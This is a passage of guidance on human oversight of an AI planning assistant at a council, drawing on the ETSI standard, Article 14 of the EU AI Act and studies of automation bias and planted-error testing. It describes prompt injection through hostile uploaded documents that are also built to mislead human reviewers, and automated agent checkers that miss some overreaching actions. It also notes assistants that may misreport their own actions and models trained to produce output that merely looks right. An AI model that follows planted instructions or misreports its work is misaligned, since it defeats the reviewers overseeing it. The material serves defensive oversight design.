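| Action attempted | Open case 2291 | Identify the intended victim |
| Result | Records system refused, because the account covers only case 3107 | Confirm that no data left |

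The last two fields should come from the records system, not the assistant, which might misreport its actions. TechRadar likewise recommends keeping records out of an agent's reach and treating the agent's own account as unverified. For critical systems with compliance requirements, the ETSI guide suggests storage where entries can be written once and never changed.

The council also has to decide how long to keep the log. According to TechRadar, a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. A log kept for only a month could be deleted before anyone looks for it, so a year would be safer. Each entry identifies the upload by number and hash without copying its contents, so the council can still delete ordinary PDFs after 90 days. It should keep a PDF for longer when the log shows a refused request, because an investigator would need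 the file as well as its hash.

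## Building in human oversight

Tight permissions and output checks can't catch a recommendation that is wrong but looks right. That job falls to people, and Principle 4 of the ETSI standard has four provisions on equipping them for it and telling users where the system's limits lie:

- **Capability (5.1.4-1, should):** Developers, System Operators or both build in the means for human oversight and maintain them.
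- **Outputs people can assess (5.1.4-2, should):** Developers make it easy for people to assess the outputs they are responsible for, for instance by making the outputs explainable.
- **Oversight as a control (5.1.4-3, shall):** Where oversight is a risk control, Developers, System Operators or both design, develop, verify and maintain technical measures that reduce the risk through it.
- **Prohibited uses (5.1.4-5, should):** Developers and System Operators tell End-users what they may not use the system for.

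### When the "shall" applies

ETSI doesn't explain why 5.1.4-3, the only mandatory provision of the four, is conditional. A likely reason is that the standard also covers systems whose outputs nobody could check case by case, such as a fraud classifier that scores thousands of payments a minute. If the standard required review screens for those systems, nobody would use the screens.

Since the council's own risk assessment triggers the requirement, the council should weigh the benefit of declaring oversight a control against the work involved. Suppose wrong recommendations would cost the council £30,000 a year if nobody checked them, and the council expects reviewers to correct half. If it declares oversight a control, it can record a residual risk of £15,000, but it must build, verify and maintain the technical measures. If a test shows that reviewers correct only a tenth of the mistakes,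 the residual risk rises to £27,000. If the council doesn't declare oversight a control, it avoids these duties but has to accept the full £30,000 risk or find another control.

In the council's threat model, a caseworker guards against retouched site plans by comparing the boundary with the official map. That is a human control, so 5.1.4-3 applies. The council would need something like a screen that shows the plan and the map side by side at the same scale, a test of whether caseworkers can spot a shifted line on it, and someone to repair the screen when the map supplier changes its format.

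An assessor can look for undeclared reliance on human oversight by removing every person from the risk assessment and checking whether any risk then exceeds the organisation's tolerance. Public statements can also show this reliance. A council would struggle to deny that oversight is one of its controls if its website promises that an officer checks every recommendation.

### Override or manual release

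The ETSI guide describes two forms of oversight. With an override, the AI system acts and a person can cancel or reverse the action. With manual release, the action waits until a person approves it. In the guide's example, a chatbot that schedules appointments or orders office supplies gets an override, because a mistake has a low to moderate impact. A feature that offers customers personalised packages gets manual release, because the legal and reputational risks are high.

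Under the guide, the choice between them depends on impact, but reversibility matters as much. The Australian booking assistant did little harm when it removed a customer from a gym's waiting list, yet an override would have been useless because the assistant couldn't undo the removal. In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* (November 2026), the EU's scientific and ethics advisers recommend stronger human oversight for deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse.

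An override also depends on somebody noticing the problem in time. If nobody checks the chatbot's order for office supplies until the invoice arrives, the chatbot is in effect acting alone.

The table sorts the planning assistant's actions on this basis.

| Action | Harm if it goes wrong | Can the council undo the harm? | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a document for a caseworker | Low | Yes | Override: the caseworker discards the summary |
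| Ask for a missing document, using a fixed template | Low | Mostly, with a second e-mail | Override: the e-mail waits 30 minutes, and a caseworker can cancel it |
| Answer an applicant's question in the chat | Moderate | Often not, because the applicant may have acted on it | Limits on what the chat can read, and a sample of answers |
| Recommend accepting a small, uncontested application | Moderate | Usually, until the council decides the case | Override, with a random sample |
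| Recommend accepting a large or contested application | High | Partly | Manual release |
| Recommend returning an application | High | Partly; the council can reopen the case but can't give back lost weeks | Manual release |

The council should ask whether it can undo the harm an action causes, not only whether it can undo the action. Nobody can recall a sent e-mail, but a second e-mail can correct a mistaken request for a document, though not the leak of a neighbour's file. When the assistant could write free text and attach files, a caseworker had to approve every message. The fixed templates removed most of the possible harm, and therefore most of the reviewing.

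Another reason to release returns manually is that the guide mentions people's right not to be subject to purely automated decisions that significantly affect them. An applicant who loses several weeks could argue that an automated return is such a decision.

### How many hours of review the council needs

If a caseworker spends 6 minutes on each of the 4,000 recommendations, the reviews take 400 hours a year. If the council instead picks only the 600 most consequential and spends 20 minutes on each, the reviews take 200 hours.

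The 600 could include the 300 or so applications that the assistant recommends returning after the online form has caught the simple omissions. The other 300 could be the largest or most contested applications that it recommends accepting. The council should choose this second group using facts in its own records, such as floor area and the number of objections, rather than the assistant's assessment of which cases are difficult.

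Checking an application without the assistant also takes a caseworker 20 minutes. A caseworker who has 20 minutes for a review can therefore do a full second check, but one who has only 6 minutes has to rely on some of the assistant's work without checking it.

The second plan leaves 3,400 acceptances that nobody reads at this stage. Suppose 5 per cent of all recommendations are wrong and the mistakes are evenly spread. Then 30 of the 200 mistakes are among the 600, and even perfect reviewers would miss the other 170. The first plan corrects more mistakes if its hurried reviewers catch more than 15 per cent of them. But if a mistake in a consequential case does ten times as much harm as one in any other case, those reviewers have to catch about 64 per cent of mistakes to prevent as much harm as perfect reviewers would under the second plan.

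The only mistakes the second plan misses are wrongful acceptances, which are what an applicant who plants hidden instructions usually wants. Unlike wrongful returns, which applicants will complain about, wrongful acceptances draw hardly any complaints, so a planning officer may discover one only when considering the case weeks later. Under this plan, a false rule in the policy library could also go unnoticed for a long time if it affects only small house extensions.

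Reviewing a random sample of the 3,400 routine acceptances would close part of the gap. Spending 10 minutes on each of 300 cases a year, or about six a week, would add 50 hours, for a total of 250. If a false rule makes one in ten routine acceptances wrong, there is an 85 per cent chance that the sample will include at least one of them within three weeks, though the reviewer would still have to recognise the error.

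The choice between the plans depends largely on how many mistakes people catch in 6 minutes, which the council has to measure.

### What reviewers need on screen

If a screen shows only "Recommend acceptance, 94% confident" above a large green button, the caseworker has nothing to check. The ETSI guide recommends displaying outputs together with the reasons for them and the logs. For a chatbot that sorts cases by urgency, the guide suggests a summary of the user inputs behind each decision and a way to change the decision before the case moves on.

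The planning assistant should show the caseworker the evidence first, with the site plan open at the right page beside the requirement it has to meet. Each finding should appear next to the passage it is based on, from the policy or the applicant's report. Ordinary code should copy these passages from the files, because a model that retypes a quotation may alter it.

A confidence figure is useful only if it matches how often the assistant has been right. If the assistant was right in 80 of the last 100 cases it marked as 94 per cent certain, the screen should show 80 per cent. If the council has no record of the assistant's accuracy, the screen can show a warning instead, for example that two readings of the document disagree.

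The caseworker also needs a real way to refuse. Refusing should take no more clicks than approving, because tired people will approve if approval takes one click and refusal takes a five-field form. "I can't tell" should be one of the options, and the time she spends on a refusal should count towards her targets.

People who lack context can approve harmful actions and block harmless ones. In a browser game described in scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, players decided whether to allow commands from an AI agent. They missed about a third of the threats, and they blocked a harmless command that clears out old build files 45 per cent of the time. They were most divided over a command that displays a settings file, with 45.9 per cent approving it. Whether that command is safe depends on what the user asked the agent to do. Players in a game have nothing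 at stake, so the rates may not carry over to work, but caseworkers would have the same difficulty judging an action shown on its own.

The guide's explanation techniques for classifiers are SHAP and LIME. SHAP works out how much each input changes a case's score in combination with the others, then divides the gap between that score and the average score among the inputs. If payments score 0.10 for fraud on average and one payment scores 0.92, SHAP might attribute 0.45 of the difference to the amount, 0.30 to the country and 0.07 to the time of day. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the case, records how the classifier scores them and fits a simple model to the results. Both techniques explain what moved the score, but neither can establish that the score is right. For example, an explanation might correctly attribute a high fraud score to an unusual country when the payment is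 legitimate and the cardholder is on holiday.

A language model's explanation of its recommendation is output from the same model, so a hostile PDF that changes the recommendation can change the explanation too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated checker for the company's coding agent, Claude Code. The checker became worse at spotting actions that went beyond the user's request when it could also read the agent's own messages and the results from its tools. Anthropic thinks that a shorter record is easier to read and makes the agent's framing less likely to influence the verdict. This is weak evidence about human reviewers, because the checker is itself a model and the test set was small. Still, the council should treat the assistant's stated reasons as claims to check, each with a link to the page that would confirm it.

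### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight for every system the Act classes as high-risk, whether or not the organisation counts oversight as a control. It is also broader than the ETSI standard because it aims to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, whether or not an attacker causes them. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, and the provider either builds them in or specifies them for the deployer to carry out.

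The article lists what overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The right-hand column suggests how the planning assistant could make this possible.

| Overseers must be able to | For the planning assistant |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and detect anomalies | A list of the drawings it tends to misread; an alert when the share of returns jumps |
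| Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output | Training, and regular checks on how often reviewers disagree with it |
| Interpret the output correctly | Source passages beside each finding |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A "check by hand" option, and the power to reopen a returned application |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | A stop button for every caseworker, after which applications go to the manual queue |

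For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must normally confirm each match separately before the deployer acts on it.

Spain's AI supervisor has published a non-binding guide to the article (AESIA, 2025). The guide calls approval before an action "human in the loop" and intervention afterwards "human on the loop". For high-risk systems, it usually recommends approval beforehand, even when there are many cases, because harm to people's rights may be hard to reverse. In one example, which resembles the planning assistant, a system proposes how much aid a family should receive, and an official examines each proposal and sets the final amount.

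Under that advice, a high-risk planning assistant would need the 400-hour plan, since the 200-hour plan lets 3,400 recommendations take effect without approval. A British council that uses its assistant only in Britain is probably not covered by the EU AI Act. A council in the EU would first have to determine whether its system is high-risk. It should also look for a newer edition of the guide, because AESIA planned to revise it after the EU approved the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the Act.

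For either form of oversight, AESIA also recommends a mechanism that switches the system off immediately and a record of both the action the system proposed and the action the person finally took. Keeping the record adds very little work, because provision 5.4.2-1 of the ETSI standard already requires System Operators to log system and user actions. The record would also show whether reviewers ever change the system's proposed actions.

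ETSI provision 5.1.4-3 requires an organisation to verify its oversight measures, whereas Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system "effectively" but doesn't expressly call for a test.

### Agents that act faster than people can read

Having a person approve each request becomes impractical when an agent takes many small steps. If an agent makes 120 requests while working on one complaint, and each takes 20 seconds to review properly, a caseworker needs 40 minutes to review them all.

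According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of the agent's permission requests; the company's earlier figure was 93 per cent. A high rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the requests are probably harmless. But about 62 per cent of users have also stopped requests from appearing, by bypassing permissions or clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permissions bypassed.

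Users also move from manual release towards override as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users. Anthropic sees this as a sign of active monitoring, which is plausible because the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing context or a correction. However, 17 per cent of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

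Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, found that 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents approved more of it over time. Between their earliest and latest reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9 to 42.4 per cent, while the number of comments on specific lines fell by 22 per cent. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient. The agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals, but the study didn't measure its quality directly. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and taking a second look at long runs of approvals. Both measures are cheap enough for a council to adopt without waiting for proof.

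An organisation can also reduce the number of decisions people have to make by batching them, so that a person approves a whole plan instead of each step. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 per cent of single requests. This suggests that they read the plans, but it doesn't measure how many dangers they catch, because some rejections surely mean only that the user wanted something else. A caseworker who sees the plan "read the complaint, read last year's letters, check the fee record, draft a reply" can object that the fee record is irrelevant, which is hard to tell from a single request to check it. Batching works only if a separate program holds the agent to the approved plan.

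Sampling suits actions that the council can reverse, because the review comes afterwards. On Anthropic's public API, only 0.8 per cent of agents' actions appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, about one request in 120 would need manual release, and the caseworker could give it her full attention. Anthropic's own model produced the estimate, and nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, so the council should count its own agent's irreversible actions before relying on this figure.

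A limit on an agent's actions requires no human attention until the agent reaches it. With about 16 applications per working day, the planning assistant has no reason to send more than, say, ten template e-mails an hour. It should stop at the eleventh until a caseworker has checked what it is doing.

The council should also set standing permissions centrally. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) reports a user study in which people often gave an agent too much or too little access to their data. Help Net Security's *How researchers are teaching AI agents to ask for permission*, which appears to describe the same study, reports that about 95 per cent of participants allowed automatic sharing at least once. When the agent brought in data it didn't need, the share of users who chose "share always" fell only from about 83 to 74 per cent.

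Vendors increasingly put an automated checker between the agent and the person. Gomes and McPeak's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* describes one for the coding tool Cursor that is more lenient when less is at stake. It blocks about 4 per cent of the actions it reviews and explains each block to the agent, which can often find a safer route. Users are interrupted in only about 7 per cent of chats. Claude Code's checker returns control to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

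These figures measure how rarely the checkers interrupt people, so they don't show how much the checkers miss. In an earlier test, Anthropic's checker let through 17 per cent of 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted. An automated checker also doesn't count as human oversight under 5.1.4-3. The council can list it as a separate control, but it should count only the requests that reach its caseworkers as human oversight.

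### Telling users what the system is not for

The council designs its oversight for particular uses, so people who use the assistant for something else may get no oversight. For example, if a caseworker asks the assistant whether to prosecute someone for building without permission, no second person checks the answer, because nobody planned for that use.

Provision 5.1.4-5 recommends telling End-users about prohibited uses. For a chatbot that summarises documents, the ETSI guide suggests reminding users at the start of each conversation not to upload classified internal documents, and explaining how these could leak. The prohibitions should come partly from the threat model. In the guide's fraud-detection example, threat modelling shows that staff could use the system to monitor a person's spending without consent, so the organisation bans this, trains its operators and audits compliance.

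Provision 5.1.4-5 is only a recommendation, but provision 5.3.1-2.1 requires System Operators to give End-users guidance on appropriate use, including limitations and potential failure modes. An operator that never mentioned prohibited uses would struggle to show that its guidance was complete.

The council could list just three prohibited uses of the assistant: deciding whether to grant permission, advising on enforcement, and building up a picture of an individual objector. A reminder is weak protection by itself, for the same reasons as other notices to staff, and the guide also recommends monitoring for prohibited uses and blocking them. Restricting the assistant to the open case already prevents it from searching all cases for one objector's letters. For enforcement questions, ordinary code could check the type of case and refer the caseworker to the legal team before the assistant answers.

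## Testing whether the human check works

Provision 5.1.4-3 requires organisations that rely on human oversight to "verify" the technical measures behind it, but the ETSI standard doesn't specify how. A supplier could claim to have verified them after testing only that the review screen loads and the refuse button works. But the measures are meant to reduce risk, and a working button doesn't do that if caseworkers approve wrong recommendations anyway. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework that draws on psychology, law and computer science, assesses oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, including harm that people cause by intervening.

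The ETSI guide recommends regularly measuring how accurate people's oversight decisions are and how well the system supports them. This falls under 5.1.4-1, which is only a recommendation, and the guide calls it "nice to have" for small organisations. But a two-person firm that counts oversight as a control still has to verify that it works.

In the guide's example, an organisation samples job candidates whom a chatbot flagged as unsuitable and checks whether staff were right to confirm or override each decision. The sample leaves out unsuitable candidates the chatbot let through. A council that copied the example and sampled only returned applications would miss every application that was wrongly accepted.

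### Automation bias and alert fatigue

Automation bias, or relying too much on a system's output, takes two forms. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), research in settings such as aviation found that people overlook problems the system doesn't flag and act on its wrong advice. A caseworker might not look for a missing drainage plan because no warning appeared, or might see that the plan is missing and still trust the system's "complete" label.

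A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, so the council needs a stricter measure. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes one that counts the cases where a person first judges correctly and then switches to the system's wrong answer. To use it, the council would have to ask caseworkers to record their own view before seeing the assistant's.

Alert fatigue is the habit of ignoring warnings after too many false ones. Suppose the planning assistant makes 4,000 recommendations, 200 of them wrong, and the screen shows a warning on 80 per cent of the wrong ones and 10 per cent of the right ones. Caseworkers then see 160 genuine warnings and 380 false ones. Because about 70 per cent of the warnings are false, caseworkers can easily get into the habit of dismissing them unread. A stricter setting that warns on 60 per cent of wrong recommendations and 2 per cent of right ones gives 120 genuine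 warnings and 76 false ones. It misses 40 more errors, but caseworkers have a reason to read the warnings because most are genuine.

Rare errors are also harder to catch. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises vigilance research which finds that people get worse at detecting a signal as it becomes rarer and as they monitor for longer. If the assistant improves, caseworkers may therefore miss a larger share of the mistakes it still makes.

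### When review removes more errors than it adds

Reviewers can also change right recommendations into wrong ones. Let *e* be the assistant's error rate, *c* the catch rate (the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers correct) and *w* the wrongful override rate (the share of right recommendations that they wrongly change). Review reduces the total number of errors only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *w*

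With 4,000 applications and an error rate of 5 per cent, the assistant makes 200 errors. Reviewers who catch 60 per cent remove 120 of them. If they also wrongly change 3 per cent of the 3,800 correct recommendations, they add 114. The council ends up with 194 errors after 400 hours of review at 6 minutes a case.

| Wrongful override rate | Errors removed | Errors added | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
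| 0% | 120 | 0 | 80 |
| 1% | 120 | 38 | 118 |
| 3% | 120 | 114 | 194 |
| 5% | 120 | 190 | 270 |
| 10% | 120 | 380 | 460 |

The break-even rate is only about 3.2 per cent because correct recommendations outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1. A more accurate assistant lowers it further. If the error rate falls to 2 per cent and the reviewers perform as before, they remove 48 errors and add about 118, so the total rises from 80 to about 150.

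Counting errors treats them all as equally bad, which they rarely are. The council's earlier estimate of £30,000 a year for 200 unchecked errors is £150 each, so catching 120 saves £18,000. Suppose 400 hours of review cost £10,000. If each wrongful override only sends a sound application to a colleague for a £20 second look, the 114 overrides cost £2,280 and review leaves the council £5,720 better off. If each one returns a complete application and also costs £150, they cost £17,100 and review leaves the council £9,100 worse off. The council should therefore have a second caseworker confirm any override that would return an application.

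The same costs determine the minimum error rate at which review is worthwhile. In an example from *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a full check takes 27 minutes and a missed error wastes 10 hours, so checking saves time on average when the chance of an error exceeds 4.5 per cent, assuming the checker catches every error. For the council, a review costs £2.50, the caseworker catches 60 per cent of errors, and each caught error saves £150, so the minimum is about 2.8 per cent before counting any wrongful overrides.

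### Planting errors

The council can't calculate any of this without knowing the catch rate. As with the staged incidents that test its training, it has to plant the errors itself:

1. Take closed cases with a known right answer, change the names, and attach a wrong recommendation.
2. Put them in the ordinary queue, unmarked.
3. Count an error as caught only if the caseworker's final decision is right.
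4. Stop each planted case before anything reaches an applicant.

The third step matters because people can notice an error and do nothing about it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They disagreed with 44 per cent of the planted errors and 10 per cent of the correct outputs. But they revised their own ratings in only 21 per cent of the cases with planted errors, barely more than the 17 per cent for correct outputs. These reviewers would have looked about twice as useful in a test that counted disagreements as in one that counted revisions.

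Failed corrections are especially harmful if nobody looks at the case again. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated checks on American food benefits that combined AI flags with ordinary review. Flagged cases got no further review, so any error that reviewers failed to correct remained. When reviewers corrected every real error that the AI flagged, 27 jurisdictions reached the target, compared with 24 when reviewers corrected 60 per cent of them.

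#### How many errors to plant

If caseworkers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 60 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 46 to 74 per cent. The council assumed in its risk assessment that reviewers would correct half the mistakes, and this result doesn't quite establish that, because the interval extends below 50 per cent. A cautious council would enter 46 per cent, which raises the residual risk from £15,000 to about £16,200.

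Narrowing the margin to 5 points either way takes about 370 planted errors. Adding that many to a queue of 4,000 would raise the error rate caseworkers encounter from 5 to 13 per cent, which could make them more alert than usual. Adding fifty would raise it only to about 6 per cent. For a council of this size, the smaller test is more realistic and takes less work.

These margins assume that the errors are independent, so the council should spread them across caseworkers. Giving fifty errors to one caseworker would measure only how well that caseworker checks.

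The wrongful override rate can be measured without planting test cases. A second officer can decide every overridden case again without seeing the first decision. At the rates above, there would be 234 overrides a year, and reviewing them at 20 minutes each would take 78 hours.

The log of overrides also gives an upper limit on the share of errors that reviewers catch. If the assistant makes about 200 errors a year and reviewers changed only 40 recommendations, they caught at most 20 per cent, even if every change was right. The council first needs to estimate the error rate. Full checks of 300 random cases would estimate a 5 per cent rate to within about 2.5 percentage points.

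#### Which errors to plant

How well people catch an AI system's errors depends heavily on the kind of error. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI system had supposedly taken from companies' emissions tables. Participants caught 82 per cent of errors such as swapped digits and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong cell. They caught only 31 per cent of errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as a valid figure.

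At roughly those rates, the same caseworkers would catch 70 per cent of the planted errors if a council planted 40 easy and 10 hard ones, but 41 per cent if it planted 10 easy and 40 hard ones. The mix should match the assistant's mistakes found in the random checks, and the council should report the number caught for each kind.

The test should also include omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to AI reviewers. The best reviewer caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that none of them caught were all omissions, information Litvak had deleted from a paper. People may not miss the same errors as AI reviewers, but a planning officer's most important question is often what the application leaves out. Litvak didn't measure false positives, so the results don't show whether using these reviewers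 would reduce the total number of errors.

#### Fairness to staff, and when to repeat the test

The ICO's *Human review*, a toolkit from the UK's data protection regulator, suggests "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information to check that reviewers' input is meaningful. Staff may regard this as a trap. The council should tell them that it plants errors, though not when, and use the results to fix the screen or the workload rather than to discipline anyone. If 40 caseworkers share 50 planted errors, each sees one or two, far too few to judge anyone's performance. Planted cases should also count towards caseworkers' targets, since they take working time.

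Planting one error a week gives the council 50 a year without a special exercise. The council should plant an extra batch when the model, the review screen or the caseload changes, because last year's catch rate was measured on different mistakes or under different working conditions.

### What experiments on reviewers have found

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most experiments on oversight use artificial tasks and indirect measures. Their results are therefore a poor guide to the council's own catch rate, but they show which problems to expect.

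*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the randomised experiment closest to the council's situation. The researchers gave 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food-benefit rules. A control group of 31 answered alone. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion for each question, and the researchers fixed in advance how many suggestions were right.

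| Share of suggestions that were right | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| No suggestions | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy most on the questions that the control group found easiest, where they cut it by two-thirds.

The last row shows the opposite problem. Caseworkers with the best chatbots could have scored at least 96 per cent by copying every suggestion, but they scored 76 per cent. On hard questions, even those who saw only correct suggestions answered wrongly 35 per cent of the time. In the formula, that is a wrongful override rate more than ten times the one assumed for the council. The researchers had asked the caseworkers not to look anything up, whereas a planning officer has the documents in front of her, so her rate should be lower, but it would have to be far lower for review to reduce errors.

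Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments found that people working with AI did worse on average than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were mainly in decision tasks. The combination tended to do better when the people alone were more accurate than the AI.

Field evidence is more encouraging. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomised trial in which child protection workers used an algorithm to help decide which reports to investigate. Hospital admissions for child injuries were 21 per cent lower than when workers had no algorithm. This supports giving staff the tool, but doesn't show how many of its mistakes they caught.

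#### Whether expertise protects reviewers

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that automation bias was much weaker, or absent, in studies where experts did a task from their own job. Many of the studies that found a strong bias used online workers with no stake in the answer.

One medical experiment gives reason to doubt that human checks reliably catch AI errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest.

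In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Doctors whose recommendations contained errors in three of the cases scored 73.3 per cent, compared with 84.9 per cent for those whose recommendations contained none. All 44 had taken a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. The trial had no untrained group, so it couldn't show whether the course helped, but the course clearly didn't stop wrong recommendations from lowering scores. The council should expect experienced planning officers to do better than new ones, but it should still test both.

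#### What improved performance

A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave half of its 72 doctors both a note on how accurate ChatGPT was on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial can't show which aid raised the scores, but the traffic light is the more likely cause because it showed doctors which cases to doubt. It resembles the council's warning that two readings of a document disagree.

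Evidence on paying people for accuracy is mixed. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, a bonus of 75 pence for the most accurate tenth of participants had no meaningful effect. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that paying for accuracy made people rely less on AI advice and override it more often, though much of the reliance remained. Without payment, people who could see the AI's wrong advice were right 27.5 per cent of the time, compared with 75.9 per cent for people who couldn't. It wouldn't be sensible for a council to pay caseworkers for each override, but it can stop rewarding speed alone.

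Not every prompt meant to make people stop and think helps them check AI work. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared several such prompts, given to people checking AI-written plans and drafts. People given a prompt about the plan's assumptions judged the work most accurately, while those given a "what if" prompt did worse than people with no prompt. Few of the differences in overreliance were statistically significant, so the council should test a prompt before adding it to the screen.

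Beck and colleagues also found that people rejected fewer figures when they had to supply the right figure after rejecting a wrong one. They missed more errors but made fewer wrongful changes, and overall accuracy didn't fall. Making refusal easier can therefore raise both the catch rate and the wrongful override rate, so the council should measure both after any change to the refuse button. The same trade-off applies to choosing reviewers. People with a low opinion of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, but they also changed more right answers.

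### Checklists or tests

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe the choice assessors face under the EU's AI Act between checklists and empirical tests. A checklist is cheap and records whether reviewers have been trained, whether they have been told about automation bias and whether there is a stop button. However, an organisation can tick every box even if its reviewers catch no errors. An empirical test measures whether reviewers catch errors, but it takes expertise and money, and the results may not apply to another workplace.

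They suggest combining the two, for example by testing where a checklist gives no clear answer. That rule has a weakness, because a checklist can give a clear answer that is wrong. A council with trained staff and a working stop button would pass and never reach the test. What should trigger a test is how much the risk assessment relies on the reviewers:

- **For every human check,** use the checklist and compare the number of overrides with the assistant's estimated error rate. This takes a few hours a year.
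- **Where the risk would exceed the council's tolerance without the human check,** plant one error a week and have a second officer decide the overridden cases.
- **Where 50 planted errors can't settle a decision,** pool results. Twenty councils that use the same supplier's assistant could each plant 20 errors and have 400 between them, enough for a margin of about 5 points on the average. Each council's own rate could still differ from it.

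Langer and colleagues also warn that, without concrete standards, an organisation can justify almost any form of oversight in hindsight. The council can guard against this by writing down the pass mark before it runs the test. The ICO expects a test plan to include the sampling method, sample size, target accuracy rates and tolerances, and senior managers to see the results. The council's plan might read: "If caseworkers catch fewer than 25 of 50 planted errors, we will stop counting review as a control until we have changed it and tested it again."

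### When somebody wants the reviewer to miss it

A catch rate for accidental errors doesn't apply to attacks. Some of the assistant's own mistakes are obvious, but an attacker will choose the kind that reviewers catch 31 per cent of the time over the kind they catch 82 per cent of the time. The attacker also writes the document that the caseworker will check. A drainage report can contain a hidden instruction for the model and, on the page the model cites, a plausible but false calculation to mislead the caseworker.

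ETSI's definition of an adversarial attack covers inputs that make an AI model produce errors. It doesn't mention inputs designed to mislead the person who reviews the model's output, so a tester who followed it closely could leave the caseworker out of the test.

Accidental errors, like deliberate attacks, can be hard for reviewers to spot. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which is about AI-generated research, argues that training on human feedback pushes models towards output that looks right to human judges. The errors that remain are then the ones people are likely to miss. This is another reason to model planted errors on the assistant's real mistakes instead of inventing obvious ones.

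The council needs a separate test for attacks. A security tester could write 20 hostile applications intended to fool both the assistant and the caseworker. If caseworkers catch 5, the council should use a catch rate of 25 per cent for this threat, whatever the rate for ordinary errors. As with the filter, repeated tries improve the attacker's odds. If nobody connects two uploads, there is a 94 per cent chance that at least one gets through. Caseworkers should therefore report a suspicious document as well as refuse it, and someone who has seen the report should check the applicant's next upload.

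Attackers can also target the conditions in which people work. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) applies threat modelling to the oversight process. The council's threat model might include an attacker who triggers hundreds of false warnings in the week before a deadline so that tired caseworkers click through a real one. To test for this, the council could plant errors in a busy week and a quiet week, then compare the share that caseworkers catch in each.

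## Showing that the requirements are met, and choosing among standards

An assessor visiting the council will ask for records first, but an organisation can produce many of the usual ones without making its AI system safer. The table sorts the planning assistant's records by how much they prove.

| Principle | Records that show conformity | Records that look adequate but prove little | Question that separates them |
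|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Awareness | Dated reviews of the course, different material for each role, results of staged incidents | An attendance register; a folder of newsletters | What did a caseworker last report about the assistant, and what did you do? |
| 2. Secure design | An assessment dated before the contract, with the rejected options; permissions exported from the records system; tests in which a hostile script replaces the model | A design document that promises "security by design"; a certificate for the supplier's data centre | If the model did whatever an attacker wanted, what would stop it? |
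| 3. Threats and risks | A threat model with an owner, a model version and a passed test for each mitigation; a signed acceptance of each residual risk | The OWASP list with "medium" or "high" beside each entry | Which setting did you change last, and how did the threat model change? |
| 4. Human responsibility | Planted-error results for each kind of error; overrides compared with the estimated error rate | A policy that an officer reviews every recommendation; a log of 4,000 approvals | How many wrong recommendations did reviewers correct, and out of how many? |

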